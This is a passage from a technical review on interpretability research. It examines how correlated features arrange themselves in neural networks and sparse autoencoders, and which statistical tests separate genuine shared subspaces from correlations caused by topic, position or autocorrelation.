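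When there were too few dimensions, the linked features moved closer together. Three linked pairs in two dimensions formed a hexagon with partners side by side. As features became active more often, partners merged into a single direction representing their sum. If two linked features have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, merging keeps their sum, which carries seven eighths of the energy, and loses their difference, which carries one eighth.

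The features in each orthogonal pair always activate together ($\phi=1$), but their values are independent once they are active, so the pair is reducible, like the Gaussian signals in the table. Orthogonality is not evidence against a shared concept, though. The coordinates of the weekday ring are also orthogonal and also turn on and off together, so neither the angle nor the co-activation distinguishes the two cases.

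### When co-occurrence brings directions together

Word occurrences in real text follow a few broad patterns, such as sport, music or the seasons, rather than forming linked sets with independent values. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on this more realistic data. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia.

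Their main finding is that interference can help. Suppose two features always have the same value $x$. The network can represent both with the same vector, whose squared length is ½. Each output is then $\tfrac12x+\tfrac12x=x$, with half coming from the other feature. The total squared weight is 1, compared with 2 if each feature had a separate unit vector.

This works for any number of features if their values vary in no more directions than the network has dimensions. The best network without a ReLU then projects the features onto those directions. If $P=W^\top W$ is the projection, the interference on feature $i$ is exactly $(1-P_{ii})\,x_i$, the part of the signal that feature $i$'s own direction doesn't supply. The total squared weight is $m$, the number of dimensions, whereas storing $n$ features separately and filtering out the interference takes a total of about $n$. Weight decay,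 a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the shared arrangement.

The geometry depended on the number of dimensions as well as on correlation. Prieto and colleagues first tested 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle. The features' directions formed a ring in the same order with fewer than six dimensions, opposite pairs with six to ten, and were orthogonal with 12.

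The Wikipedia networks showed a similar dependence. Related words formed clear clusters in 200 dimensions and weaker ones in 800, but adding weight decay brought the clusters back. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a ring, since January occurs with February and December more often than with August. "Christmas" aligned with December, and "summer" with the months it occurs with. A linear decoder recovered the month features with an average $R^2$ of 0.98, even though no two were orthogonal.

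The network relied heavily on context to reconstruct rarer words. It reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames with $R^2$ above 0.5 in real passages, but close to zero when the word was the only input. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles". When similar surrounding words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal.

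In Elhage and colleagues' networks, co-occurring features ended up side by side when there was no room to separate them, but Prieto and colleagues show that placing them close together can be the efficient solution when a few patterns explain most of the variation. Agreement between co-occurrence and geometry is then weaker evidence, because the co-occurrence may have produced the geometry. A method that finds the plane of the months may also group "Christmas" with them, which makes sense as a description of the text even though Christmas isn't a month.

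The experiment still differs greatly from a language model. Its inputs have no word order, and a block of 20 lines can mention several months, whereas a single token names at most one. The network also only has to reproduce its input. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain when each arrangement occurs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that the outcome depends on the distribution of the features and the training objective, not on correlation alone.

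Shared geometry can also arise without co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers on a clock face and another to state the relative positions of pairs of large US cities. No pair appeared twice, so the data contained no correlations between particular numbers or cities. The first network still arranged its numbers in circles, and the second arranged its cities as a map. When the researchers kept the map coordinates and replaced all the other dimensions, over 90% of the total, with their averages, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinates instead, it fell to 22%.

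They call such coordinates *value-coding* features, because each carries a number that the network computes with. *Presence-coding* features only mark whether something is there. To tell the two apart, they suggest checking whether a structure mirrors patterns of co-activation, which would point to presence-coding features packed together. Both explanations could apply to some concepts. For example, months co-occur in a cycle, and a model that does calendar arithmetic also needs each month's place in the year.

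### How an SAE can blend correlated features

Decoder directions may be closer together than the model's own features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a test of an SAE on five artificial features, one of which was correlated with the other four. The SAE could use an average of 1.8 latents per input, when the correct number was 2.0. The latents for the other four features pointed partly along the first feature's direction when the correlation was positive, and partly away from it when the correlation was negative. This effect grew with the strength of the correlation and disappeared when the correlation was zero.

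*Feature Hedging* (2025) found a similar effect in SAEs with too few latents. In one case, a single latent had to represent two features, the second of which occurred only alongside the first. Reconstruction error was lowest when the latent's direction lay between the first feature's direction and the sum of the two. An SAE with enough latents recovered the true directions, but nobody knows how many latents are enough for a real language model.

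Frequent co-occurrence may also limit, in general, whether feature directions can be identified from data. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that data determine the feature directions, apart from splitting one feature into several, under conditions that include low co-occurrence. The proof requires that, for any two features, the share of one's occurrences on which the other is also present be far below $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of features. In their simulation with 256 features, the share of features the SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 1/16.

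For 16,384 features the limit would be 1/128, or 0.8%. In the topic-gated pair, each latent is present on half of the other's tokens. The simulation used Chen and colleagues' training method, so the limit for other SAEs may differ. But the pairs that a co-activation method selects probably have the least reliable directions.

### Co-occurrence and regions of the dictionary

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest test of whether co-occurrence predicts geometry. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 latents at layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. Two latents co-occurred if both were active somewhere in the same block. They then clustered the latents by co-occurrence alone, without using their decoder directions, and called the clusters *lobes*.

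With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose split mainly into short messages and dialogue on one side and scientific papers on the other. To compare the lobes with geometry, Li and colleagues used two measures:

- They clustered the latents again by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and computed the mutual information between the two clusterings, corrected for chance agreement.
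- They trained a linear classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction and tested it on the 20% of latents they had held out.

Li and colleagues tried five co-occurrence statistics, and $\phi$ gave the best match on both measures. Their null hypothesis was that co-occurring latents are spread evenly through activation space. They simulated it by shuffling the geometric cluster labels for the first measure and by replacing the decoder directions with random ones for the second. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above these baselines.

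Numbers like these rule out chance, but they are a poor measure of how close the match is, because chance agreement between clusterings of 16,000 items hardly varies. If both clusterings split the latents into equal halves, for example, a result 954 standard deviations above chance requires only about 64% of the latents to fall into matching halves, compared with 50% by chance.

A perfect match would not establish a small shared subspace either. For example, every latent in the code lobe could have a component of 0.2 along one common direction and be otherwise random. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the other latents would typically have a component of about 0.02 along that direction, and a linear classifier could separate the groups almost without error. But the average cosine similarity between two latents in the code lobe would be only 0.04. About 96% of each latent's squared length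 would lie outside the common direction, and the thousands of latents in the lobe would together span the whole space.

The lobes are therefore good evidence that latents active in similar documents lie in the same broad region. But a region can contain latents for algebra, Python indentation and software licences, which are not coordinates of a single concept. Any direction shared by code latents would also be enough to reject the null hypothesis, including one the SAE added by blending correlated features. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms.

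A long block can connect latents that same-token statistics would miss. For example, latents for Monday and Tuesday rarely fire on the same token but can easily fire within the same block of 256 tokens. However, a long block also connects them to latents for anything else the document mentions.

*SAE Latent Co-occurrence* gives more specific evidence for grouping by co-occurrence. It reports clusters of co-occurring latents in GPT-2 that map out interpretable subspaces, including one that seems to describe position within a web address. The effect was strongest in small SAEs. A larger dictionary can give each value of a concept its own latent, but a small one has to represent values by combinations of latents, which makes co-activation informative.

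### Latents of one subspace that rarely occur together

In their paper on concept manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues study how an SAE divides a curved, low-dimensional shape among its latents. They say that an SAE *captures* a shape $\mathcal{M}$ lying in $k$ dimensions, up to an error $\varepsilon$, if one fixed set $S$ of at most $k$ latents reconstructs every point on it:

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_{i\in S}f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for all }x\in\mathcal{M}$$

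They prove that capture follows from accurate reconstruction if $k$ latents span the shape's subspace and every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value. For a ring, $k=2$ and the limit is 1/3. Seven latents spaced evenly around the ring don't meet this condition, since neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62. The theorem also assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the latents, which a trained encoder only approximates.

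A ring is harder to capture than the definition implies. SAE activations cannot be negative, so two latents can represent only points in the wedge between their directions, and a ring centred on zero needs at least three. With four latents spaced at right angles around the ring, each is active on half of it. Neighbouring latents are both active on a quarter of the ring, exactly as often as expected by chance, while opposite latents are never active together. The same set of latents can be active at every point on the ring only if all the points share an offset, such as a common "weekday" component.

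Shattering, where latents divide the shape with little overlap, and dilution, where they overlap heavily, are the two forms of what Bhalla and colleagues call *tiling*. (Delisle and Tan's tiles, the latents that jointly reconstruct massive activations, are a different phenomenon.)

Training encourages SAEs to tile a shape, covering it with more latents that are each active less often. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that tiling can slightly lower an SAE's total loss. This agrees with Dalili and Mahdavi's proof that extra directions inside a subspace lower the penalised loss.

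Bhalla and colleagues looked for these patterns at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using five SAE designs and concepts such as age, temperature, colour and the calendar year. Individual latents reconstructed local patches of a shape, and they covered the whole shape only in combination. Different SAEs divided the same shape differently, so their decoder directions matched poorly. Their latent activations matched well, though, when they were compared only on points from one concept.

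The year latents show that a co-activation statistic cannot distinguish latents gated by a shared concept from latents gated by a shared topic. Some responded to the final digit and were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Suppose one latent is active for years ending in 4 and another for the 1990s. If all the years of a century are equally common, each is active on a tenth of year tokens and both on a hundredth, so they are independent on those tokens. Over all tokens, their $\phi$ is about 0.1, because both are inactive on tokens that are not years. The same formula gives $\phi$ for two latents gated by topic, with the topic in place of "the token is a year".

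### Couplings that allow for the other latents

To find the latents that belong to one shape, Bhalla and colleagues borrowed the *Ising model* from physics, where it describes magnets made of many small parts that each point up or down. They set $s_i=+1$ when latent $i$ is active and $s_i=-1$ when it is not, and fitted

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_ih_is_i\Big)$$

The *fields* $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active. The *couplings* $J_{ij}$ describe how pairs of latents depend on each other once the state of every other latent is known. $J_{ij}=0$ means that $i$ and $j$ are independent given the rest. The model implies

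$$\log\frac{P(s_i=+1\mid\text{rest})}{P(s_i=-1\mid\text{rest})}=2\Big(h_i+\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}s_j\Big)$$

so fitting it is much like running a logistic regression that predicts each latent from all the others. With only two latents, the coupling has a simple form:

$$J_{12}=\frac14\log\frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}}$$

Here $p_{11}$ is the share of tokens on which both are active, $p_{10}$ the share on which only the first is, and so on.

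For the topic-gated pair, the ratio inside the logarithm is 37, so $J_{12}$ is 0.90, a strong coupling. If the model also includes a latent that marks the topic exactly, the pair's coupling drops to zero, because the topic explains their association. Bhalla and colleagues name topic as an example of the indirect influence they want to remove. But the model can correct only for what its latents capture, so if they track the topic imperfectly, some of the false coupling remains.

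Couplings are also far more sensitive to mutual exclusion than $\phi$ is. If latents for Monday and Tuesday are never active together, $p_{11}=0$ and $J_{12}$ is minus infinity, although $\phi$ is only −0.001. In practice, a penalty on large couplings keeps the estimate finite. Detecting the exclusion takes a lot of text. If each latent is active on one token in 700, chance would produce about two joint activations in a million tokens, so observing none is weak evidence of exclusion. Observing none in ten million tokens would be much stronger evidence, because chance would produce about 20.

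Bhalla and colleagues expect a different pattern of signs for each way of representing a shape, and they summarise a group by the average sign of its couplings:

| Regime | Size of the group | Couplings | Average sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the number of dimensions | Mostly positive | Near +1 |
| Shattering | Much larger | Mostly negative | Near −1 |
| Dilution | Much larger | Mixed | Near 0 |

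They therefore group latents by the strength of their couplings, ignoring the sign. They use a standard algorithm to search for sets of latents that are strongly coupled to each other, then check whether a few principal components account for most of each set's activity.

Negative couplings are also ambiguous. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that excluded each other shared a line because this saved space, whether or not they had anything else in common. Strong exclusion and a shared subspace can therefore be expected both from related features, such as Monday and Tuesday, and from unrelated features that the model has packed together.

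### How well the couplings recover known groups

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. Each input was the sum of points from four of them. The couplings recovered the correct groups most clearly when the SAE used about 8 to 16 latents per input. This makes sense because four shapes with one to four dimensions each need roughly ten latents. With fewer latents, different shapes shared the same ones, and with many more, the groups broke into fragments.

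This test left out the main difficulty, which is separating shapes that tend to occur together. The four shapes in each input were chosen at random, so no two shapes occurred together more often than any others. The experiment therefore shows only that couplings can find the latents of one shape.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers compared five measures of similarity between latents: the cosine similarity of decoder directions, the conditional probability of co-activation, the plain correlation of activations, pointwise mutual information (the logarithm of co-activation relative to chance) and Ising couplings. They used labelled data to choose three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature, then looked for high similarity within each concept and low similarity between concepts. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity and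 plain correlation failed to recover the groups.

The nine latents form only 36 pairs, nine of which join latents for the same concept, and Bhalla and colleagues judged the result from a plot of the similarities. Conditional co-activation also did well without correcting for indirect influence, so the test gives little reason to think that the correction mattered. Colours, weekdays and temperature come from fairly different contexts, so a harder test would use latents for the months, the seasons and Christmas, which do occur together.

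Conditional co-activation probably also succeeds partly because of dilution, in which latents for one concept overlap. If a concept were fully shattered, its latents would never be active together, and the measure would be zero, as it would be for many unrelated pairs.

The researchers applied the full method to a dictionary of 32,768 latents, and it returned groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which they already knew about. It also found a new group that seems to represent the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing, which they present as an example of how the method can generate hypotheses. The group might represent a scale of uncertainty, but latents for scientific writing would tend to be active together even without such a scale.

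Bhalla and colleagues note that latents that respond to several things blur the couplings, and that the quality of the groups is limited by how well the SAE has divided the shape. Strong couplings produce clear groups if they are consistently positive or consistently negative. Dilution, which they mostly found in Llama, produces mixed couplings that do not form clear groups. They consider grouping latents after training the best tool available for now, but a workaround until researchers have methods that look for whole shapes from the start.

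## Tests that separate shared structure from shared context

To interpret a correlation between two latents, a researcher needs to know how large it could be if the latents were unrelated. Latents that change slowly across token positions can have a very large correlation by chance, even if they share no topic, position or sink.

### Why independent slow signals often correlate

In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule called strong correlations between unrelated time series *nonsense correlations*. One of his examples was the correlation between the death rate and the share of marriages held in the Church of England. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated ten neurons and an unrelated behavioural variable, all drifting slowly over 200 trials. A standard significance test found a relationship in all 1,000 simulations. The same problem occurs in real recordings. The Transmitter's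 *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical study in which 70% of the neurons in a mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices.

A slow signal makes only a few large swings in a document, and a few swings can easily line up by chance. The number of tokens therefore overstates the amount of evidence. Let $r_x(k)$ be the correlation between signal $x$ and its own value $k$ tokens earlier. If $x$ and $y$ are independent, the products $x_ty_t$ and $x_{t-k}\,y_{t-k}$ have a correlation of $r_x(k)\,r_y(k)$, so they are partly redundant. Adding up this redundancy gives an effective sample size of

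$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{T}{1 + 2\sum_{k\ge1} r_x(k)\,r_y(k)}$$

Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace an early version of this formula to 1935. Suppose both signals have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.99 that decays geometrically. The products of their autocorrelations at lag $k$ are then $0.9801^k$, which sum to 49.3. The denominator is 99.5, so a text of 1,000 tokens counts as about 10 independent samples. The standard error of the correlation is 0.32 instead of 0.03, which puts a correlation of 0.5 at 1.6 standard errors from zero instead of 16.

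The formula multiplies the two autocorrelations, so a latent that is active on isolated, unpredictable tokens needs almost no correction, however slowly its partner varies. Afyouni and colleagues saw the same pattern in brain scans. They correlated activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of a different person's brain, so about six correlations should have passed a 5% test by chance. Without a correction, 40 passed, and with one, three passed. The correction hardly changed the score of a region with almost no autocorrelation.

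At the other extreme, two signals may both be constant within each document. The finite-length version of the formula, which weights lag $k$ by $1-k/T$, then has a denominator of $T$, so each document counts as one sample.

A long enough text removes chance correlations between independent signals if the influence of each signal's past values fades over time. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) cites the standard result that the correlation between two such series settles around zero. Random walks accumulate every past change, so the correlation between two independent walks can stay far from zero however long they run. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, cite a limiting standard deviation of 0.49 for this correlation. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random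 walks*, found limiting standard deviations of 0.47 and 0.33 for two common rank correlations. A signal in a language model that drifts for longer than a document lasts will look much like a random walk, though it is not literally one.

Chance alignments differ from document to document, so they average out over a corpus. A thousand documents like the one above have about 10,000 effective samples. However, 16,384 latents form 134 million pairs, and 6.7 million of them would pass a 5% test by chance. Keeping the risk of even one false pair at 5% requires a threshold of about 6.3 standard errors, which is a correlation of 0.063 in this corpus. Most of the correlations discussed so far would easily exceed that. On a large corpus, the harder problem is therefore real correlations that come from a shared context.

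### Permuting documents and shifting tokens

A researcher can test for a particular kind of link between latents by comparing the real data with surrogate data that lack it. Shuffling one latent's activations across tokens produces such surrogates, but it also destroys that latent's own autocorrelation. Yuan and Shou (2024) explain in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* that the surrogates then correlate too weakly, which makes the real data look exceptional. Zhu and Xie proved that when this test uses a measure of nonlinear dependence, the probability that it declares two independent random walks dependent approaches 1 as the walks get longer.

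Testing on held-out tokens fails for a similar reason. When Harris trained a predictor on a random 90% of trials and tested it on the rest, the predictor appeared to work in every simulation, even though the signals were unrelated. Holding out contiguous blocks still gave false positives in 54% of simulations for one type of variable and 92% for another. To confirm a group of latents, researchers should therefore hold out whole documents.

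Two kinds of surrogate preserve autocorrelation better:

- **Permuting whole documents.** The researcher pairs latent $i$'s activations in one document with latent $j$'s activations in another document of the same length. Harris calls the equivalent for brain recordings session permutation, and notes that it takes at least five sessions to reach significance. Token positions stay aligned, but the two latents no longer share a text.
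- **Circular shifts.** The researcher moves one latent's activations along by a random number of tokens within the same document, and wraps the end round to the beginning. The latents still share a text, but token positions no longer match.

The table gives the average result for four pairs from earlier sections, using energy correlations for the first two pairs and plain correlations for the others. We assume that weekdays are spread evenly over the corpus. A pair passes a test if its real value is clearly higher than its surrogate values.

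| Pair | Real data | Documents permuted | Permuted within each topic | Circular shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coordinates of the weekday ring | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two unrelated latents gated by topic | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Two unrelated latents that follow position | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Two dimensions with a massive value on the first token | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0 |

The weekday ring passes every test. Permuting documents freely fails to reject the topic pair, and circular shifts fail to reject the position and first-token pairs. Only permuting documents within each topic rejects all three false pairs, but it requires topic labels. Without labels, the best option is to drop sink tokens, standardise each latent at each position, and then use circular shifts.

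These tests also reject some real subspace features. The position code curves through several dimensions, but its coordinates stay correlated when documents are permuted, so a permutation test rejects it. A circular shift test would reject a concept that needs two dimensions and stays constant through each document.

None of the tests properly handles topic changes within a document. If an article turns from football to tax halfway through, its tax latents become active together at a point specific to that article. Both kinds of surrogate break this alignment, so unrelated tax latents pass. Shifting by only ten tokens would preserve most of the alignment and still separate the coordinates of an isolated weekday, but it would also reject a genuine concept that changes slowly. Two different things that tend to occur on the same token, like smoke and fire, will pass at any shift.

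Circular shifts have a technical flaw too, because wrapping makes the first and last tokens neighbours and can create a sudden jump. In Harris's simulations they gave many more false positives than linear shifts, which avoid wrapping. For a linear shift test, the researcher cuts $r$ tokens from each end of one series and slides the other past it, from $-r$ to $r$. If $B$ of the $2r+1$ alignments correlate at least as strongly as the true one, then

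$$u = \frac{B}{r+1}$$

can serve as a p-value. Dividing by $2r+1$ would be too generous, because neighbouring shifts are nearly copies of each other. With $r=19$, the true alignment has to beat all 38 others to reach the 5% level. Harris's version of this test gave false positives in under 3% of simulations and detected 89 to 100% of the real relationships. In *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020), which tested the method on series that jump between discrete states, it wrongly rejected independence in 10 of 1,000 simulations.

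The guarantee for linear shifts requires at least one of the series to be stationary. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for time shifts when both series are stationary, however strong their autocorrelation. Activations in a language model are not stationary, because their statistics change with position, so these guarantees hold only approximately for latents.

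### What centring removes and what it adds

Subtracting the mean for each position and each context changes the data themselves. This works well on the plain correlation of the topic pair, which falls from 0.47 to 0. Each latent is active on a random half of the tokens in the topic's documents, so its centred values in those documents are about $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, independently of the other latent.

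The energy correlation, though, rises from 0.47 to 1. Both latents are now $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ on every token of the topic and 0 everywhere else, so their squares are $\tfrac14$ on the topic and 0 elsewhere. Centring removes the difference in averages between documents but not the difference in variability. To correct an energy correlation, a researcher has to square first, then subtract each document's mean square.

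Centring also removes real features that are constant through a document. Features that change slowly lose part of their variance, because the mean of a short document follows their changes. A feature with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.99 loses 18% of its variance in documents of 1,000 tokens and 73% in documents of 100.

In short documents centring creates negative correlations between tokens as well. Take $T$ independent values with variance 1 and subtract their mean $\bar x$. For any two different tokens $s$ and $t$,

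$$\mathrm{Var}(x_t-\bar x)=1-\frac1T,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_s-\bar x,\;x_t-\bar x)=-\frac1T,\qquad \mathrm{Corr}=-\frac{1}{T-1}$$

Subtracting a signal's mean over a document makes its values add up to zero, so each token's covariances with all the tokens in the document, including itself, also add up to zero. If the original values are independent and identically distributed, the centred values of any two different tokens have a correlation of $-1/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. This is only $-0.001$ for 1,000 tokens, but $-0.25$ for five. The zero-sum constraint applies to every signal, so a persistent signal with positive covariances between nearby tokens must have negative ones between distant tokens. Its autocorrelation will then fall below zero at long lags, as if the signal tended to reverse, even if it never does.

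Position means cause the same effect between sequences, with the number of sequences $C$ in place of $T$. Song and Zhong used 6,400 sequences, so the effect is negligible in their data.

### Partial correlation given topic

Instead of removing everything constant, a researcher can remove only what a topic label $z$ predicts. The partial correlation is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

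In the topic pair, each latent has a correlation of 0.69 with an exact topic label. The product of the two is 0.47, equal to $r_{xy}$, so the partial correlation is 0. A less accurate label removes less. If it has a correlation of 0.9 with the true topic and its errors are random, a partial correlation of 0.15 remains, which is easily significant in a large corpus. (Ising couplings rest on the same idea, with all the other latents in place of the label.)

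The label can also be too specific. If $z$ marks weekday tokens, it removes the shared switch that connects the two coordinates of the weekday ring, and their energy correlation changes from 0.33 to $-1$. A label derived from the latents themselves is even riskier. Suppose two independent latents are each active on 1% of tokens, and the label marks every token where at least one is active. The latents then have a correlation of $-0.99$ among the marked tokens, because a marked token without one of them must have the other.

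Autocorrelation makes a partial correlation harder to test than an ordinary one. Permuting documents no longer works, because both latents depend on the topic even if nothing else connects them. Harris describes an approximate alternative. Let $X_i$ and $Y_i$ be the two latents' activations in document $i$, and let $P_{ij}$ remove whatever the topic signals of documents $i$ and $j$ can predict. With $\rho$ for the correlation and $N$ documents,

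$$G_i=\frac1N\sum_{j}\Big[\rho(X_i;\,P_{ij}Y_i)-\rho(X_j;\,P_{ij}Y_i)\Big]$$

$G_i$ measures how much better the topic-corrected $Y_i$ matches the other latent in its own document than in different documents. If topic explains the whole connection between the latents, the $G_i$ average zero, which a t-test can check. The topic signal has to vary within documents, because removing a constant signal is the same as subtracting the document mean.

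*Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) removes the effects of the control variables from both series, then circularly shifts what is left of one of them. In one application this gave a p-value of 0.0175, about three times the p-value from shifting the uncorrected series.

### Transformers with random weights

Another baseline is to run the whole analysis on a transformer with random weights. This model has learned nothing, so any groups that appear must come from the text or the architecture, for instance from causal averaging.

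In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on trained and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe each latent from examples, then measured how well the descriptions predicted where the latent was active. The description scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially at the larger sizes. Scores fell almost to chance only when every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding, so a consistent vector for each token is enough to produce latents that a language model can describe.

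Latents in random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every layer, whereas those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues did not measure co-variation, but their result suggests that latents for "plaintiff" and "defendant" would be active in the same documents even in a random model, because the words appear together.

The random-model baseline is good at exposing artefacts of the architecture but misses those that arise in training, such as massive activations. It can also be too strict. A random model preserves much of its input's structure, so a group may appear in both models and still represent a concept that the trained model uses. Comparing how well the groups fit into small subspaces is more informative than discarding every group that the two models share.

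The type of random weights also matters. Heap and colleagues used both Pythia's initial weights and weights redrawn to match the mean and variance of the trained ones. Zuo and colleagues found similarity between neighbouring activations in untrained models, but it largely disappeared with larger weights, so a persistence baseline could depend heavily on which type of random weights a researcher chooses.

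Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. They fixed the encoder or decoder at random values, or kept the decoder close to random values, and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and explained 79% of the variance, compared with 0.90 and 85% for fully trained SAEs. An SAE with a random decoder would be a useful control for grouping, because its decoder directions were chosen without any data. If a grouping method finds equally convincing subspaces in this SAE, learned decoder directions are not responsible for those subspaces.

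### Changing the text and the activations

All these corrections use observational data to estimate what an experiment could establish directly. In the method Harris found most reliable, the experimenter generates one of the two variables at random. This is often impossible in neuroscience but easy with a language model, since the researcher controls the text. For example, a researcher can write documents in which separate coin tosses decide whether each one is in French and whether it is a legal text. Latents for French and for legal language should then stop varying together, while the coordinates of one concept should still vary together. (Luo and colleagues' spliced documents worked similarly but broke every link between sentences at once.) The drawback is that the researcher has to know in advance which variables to separate.

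Changing the activations tests whether the model treats a group as one variable. If later layers read the weekday plane linearly, the score for day $d$ is $a\cos\theta_d+b\sin\theta_d$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activation's coordinates in the plane. Moving the activation in any direction within the plane then changes the scores of at least six of the seven days, so no choice of axes gives each axis its own effect. In a plane spanned by French and legal language, moving along one axis should change the language of the next words, and moving along the other should change their legal content. Axes with separate effects are therefore good evidence that a group combines two features.

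Two coordinates interact when changing both has a different effect from the sum of the separate changes. Interaction is an unreliable test for shared structure. The linear weekday plane represents one variable but has no interaction in its scores, and normalisation can create an interaction between unrelated features because it rescales the whole activation.

Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B step by step from the average for one value of a concept to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The output probabilities changed smoothly and predictably, as expected for a single variable, including when the model had to name a colour from its hex code or describe a temperature in words. However, they located these concepts with templates that varied a known quantity, not with their method for grouping latents, so the experiment does not test the groups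 that method found.

Engels and colleagues found a weekday plane, and Dalili and Mahdavi found a month group, both without using labels. The plane and the group both affected the model's output, but neither was found from how features vary together over time. Dalili and Mahdavi also tested their group by removing it instead of moving activations within it. This is a weaker test, because removing two unrelated features that both support a month name could have the same effect.

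Interventions need strong controls too. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs scored 0.73 on a benchmark that tests whether researchers can edit one fact about something without changing others, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. A successful edit therefore doesn't by itself establish that a group is correct. Latents that are active together as often as those in the group being tested, but represent different things, would be a better control than a random group.

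For slow features, the researcher also has to change the activations on every token that carries the feature. If only the last token's activations are changed, attention can copy the old value back from earlier tokens, and a genuine subspace may seem to have no effect.
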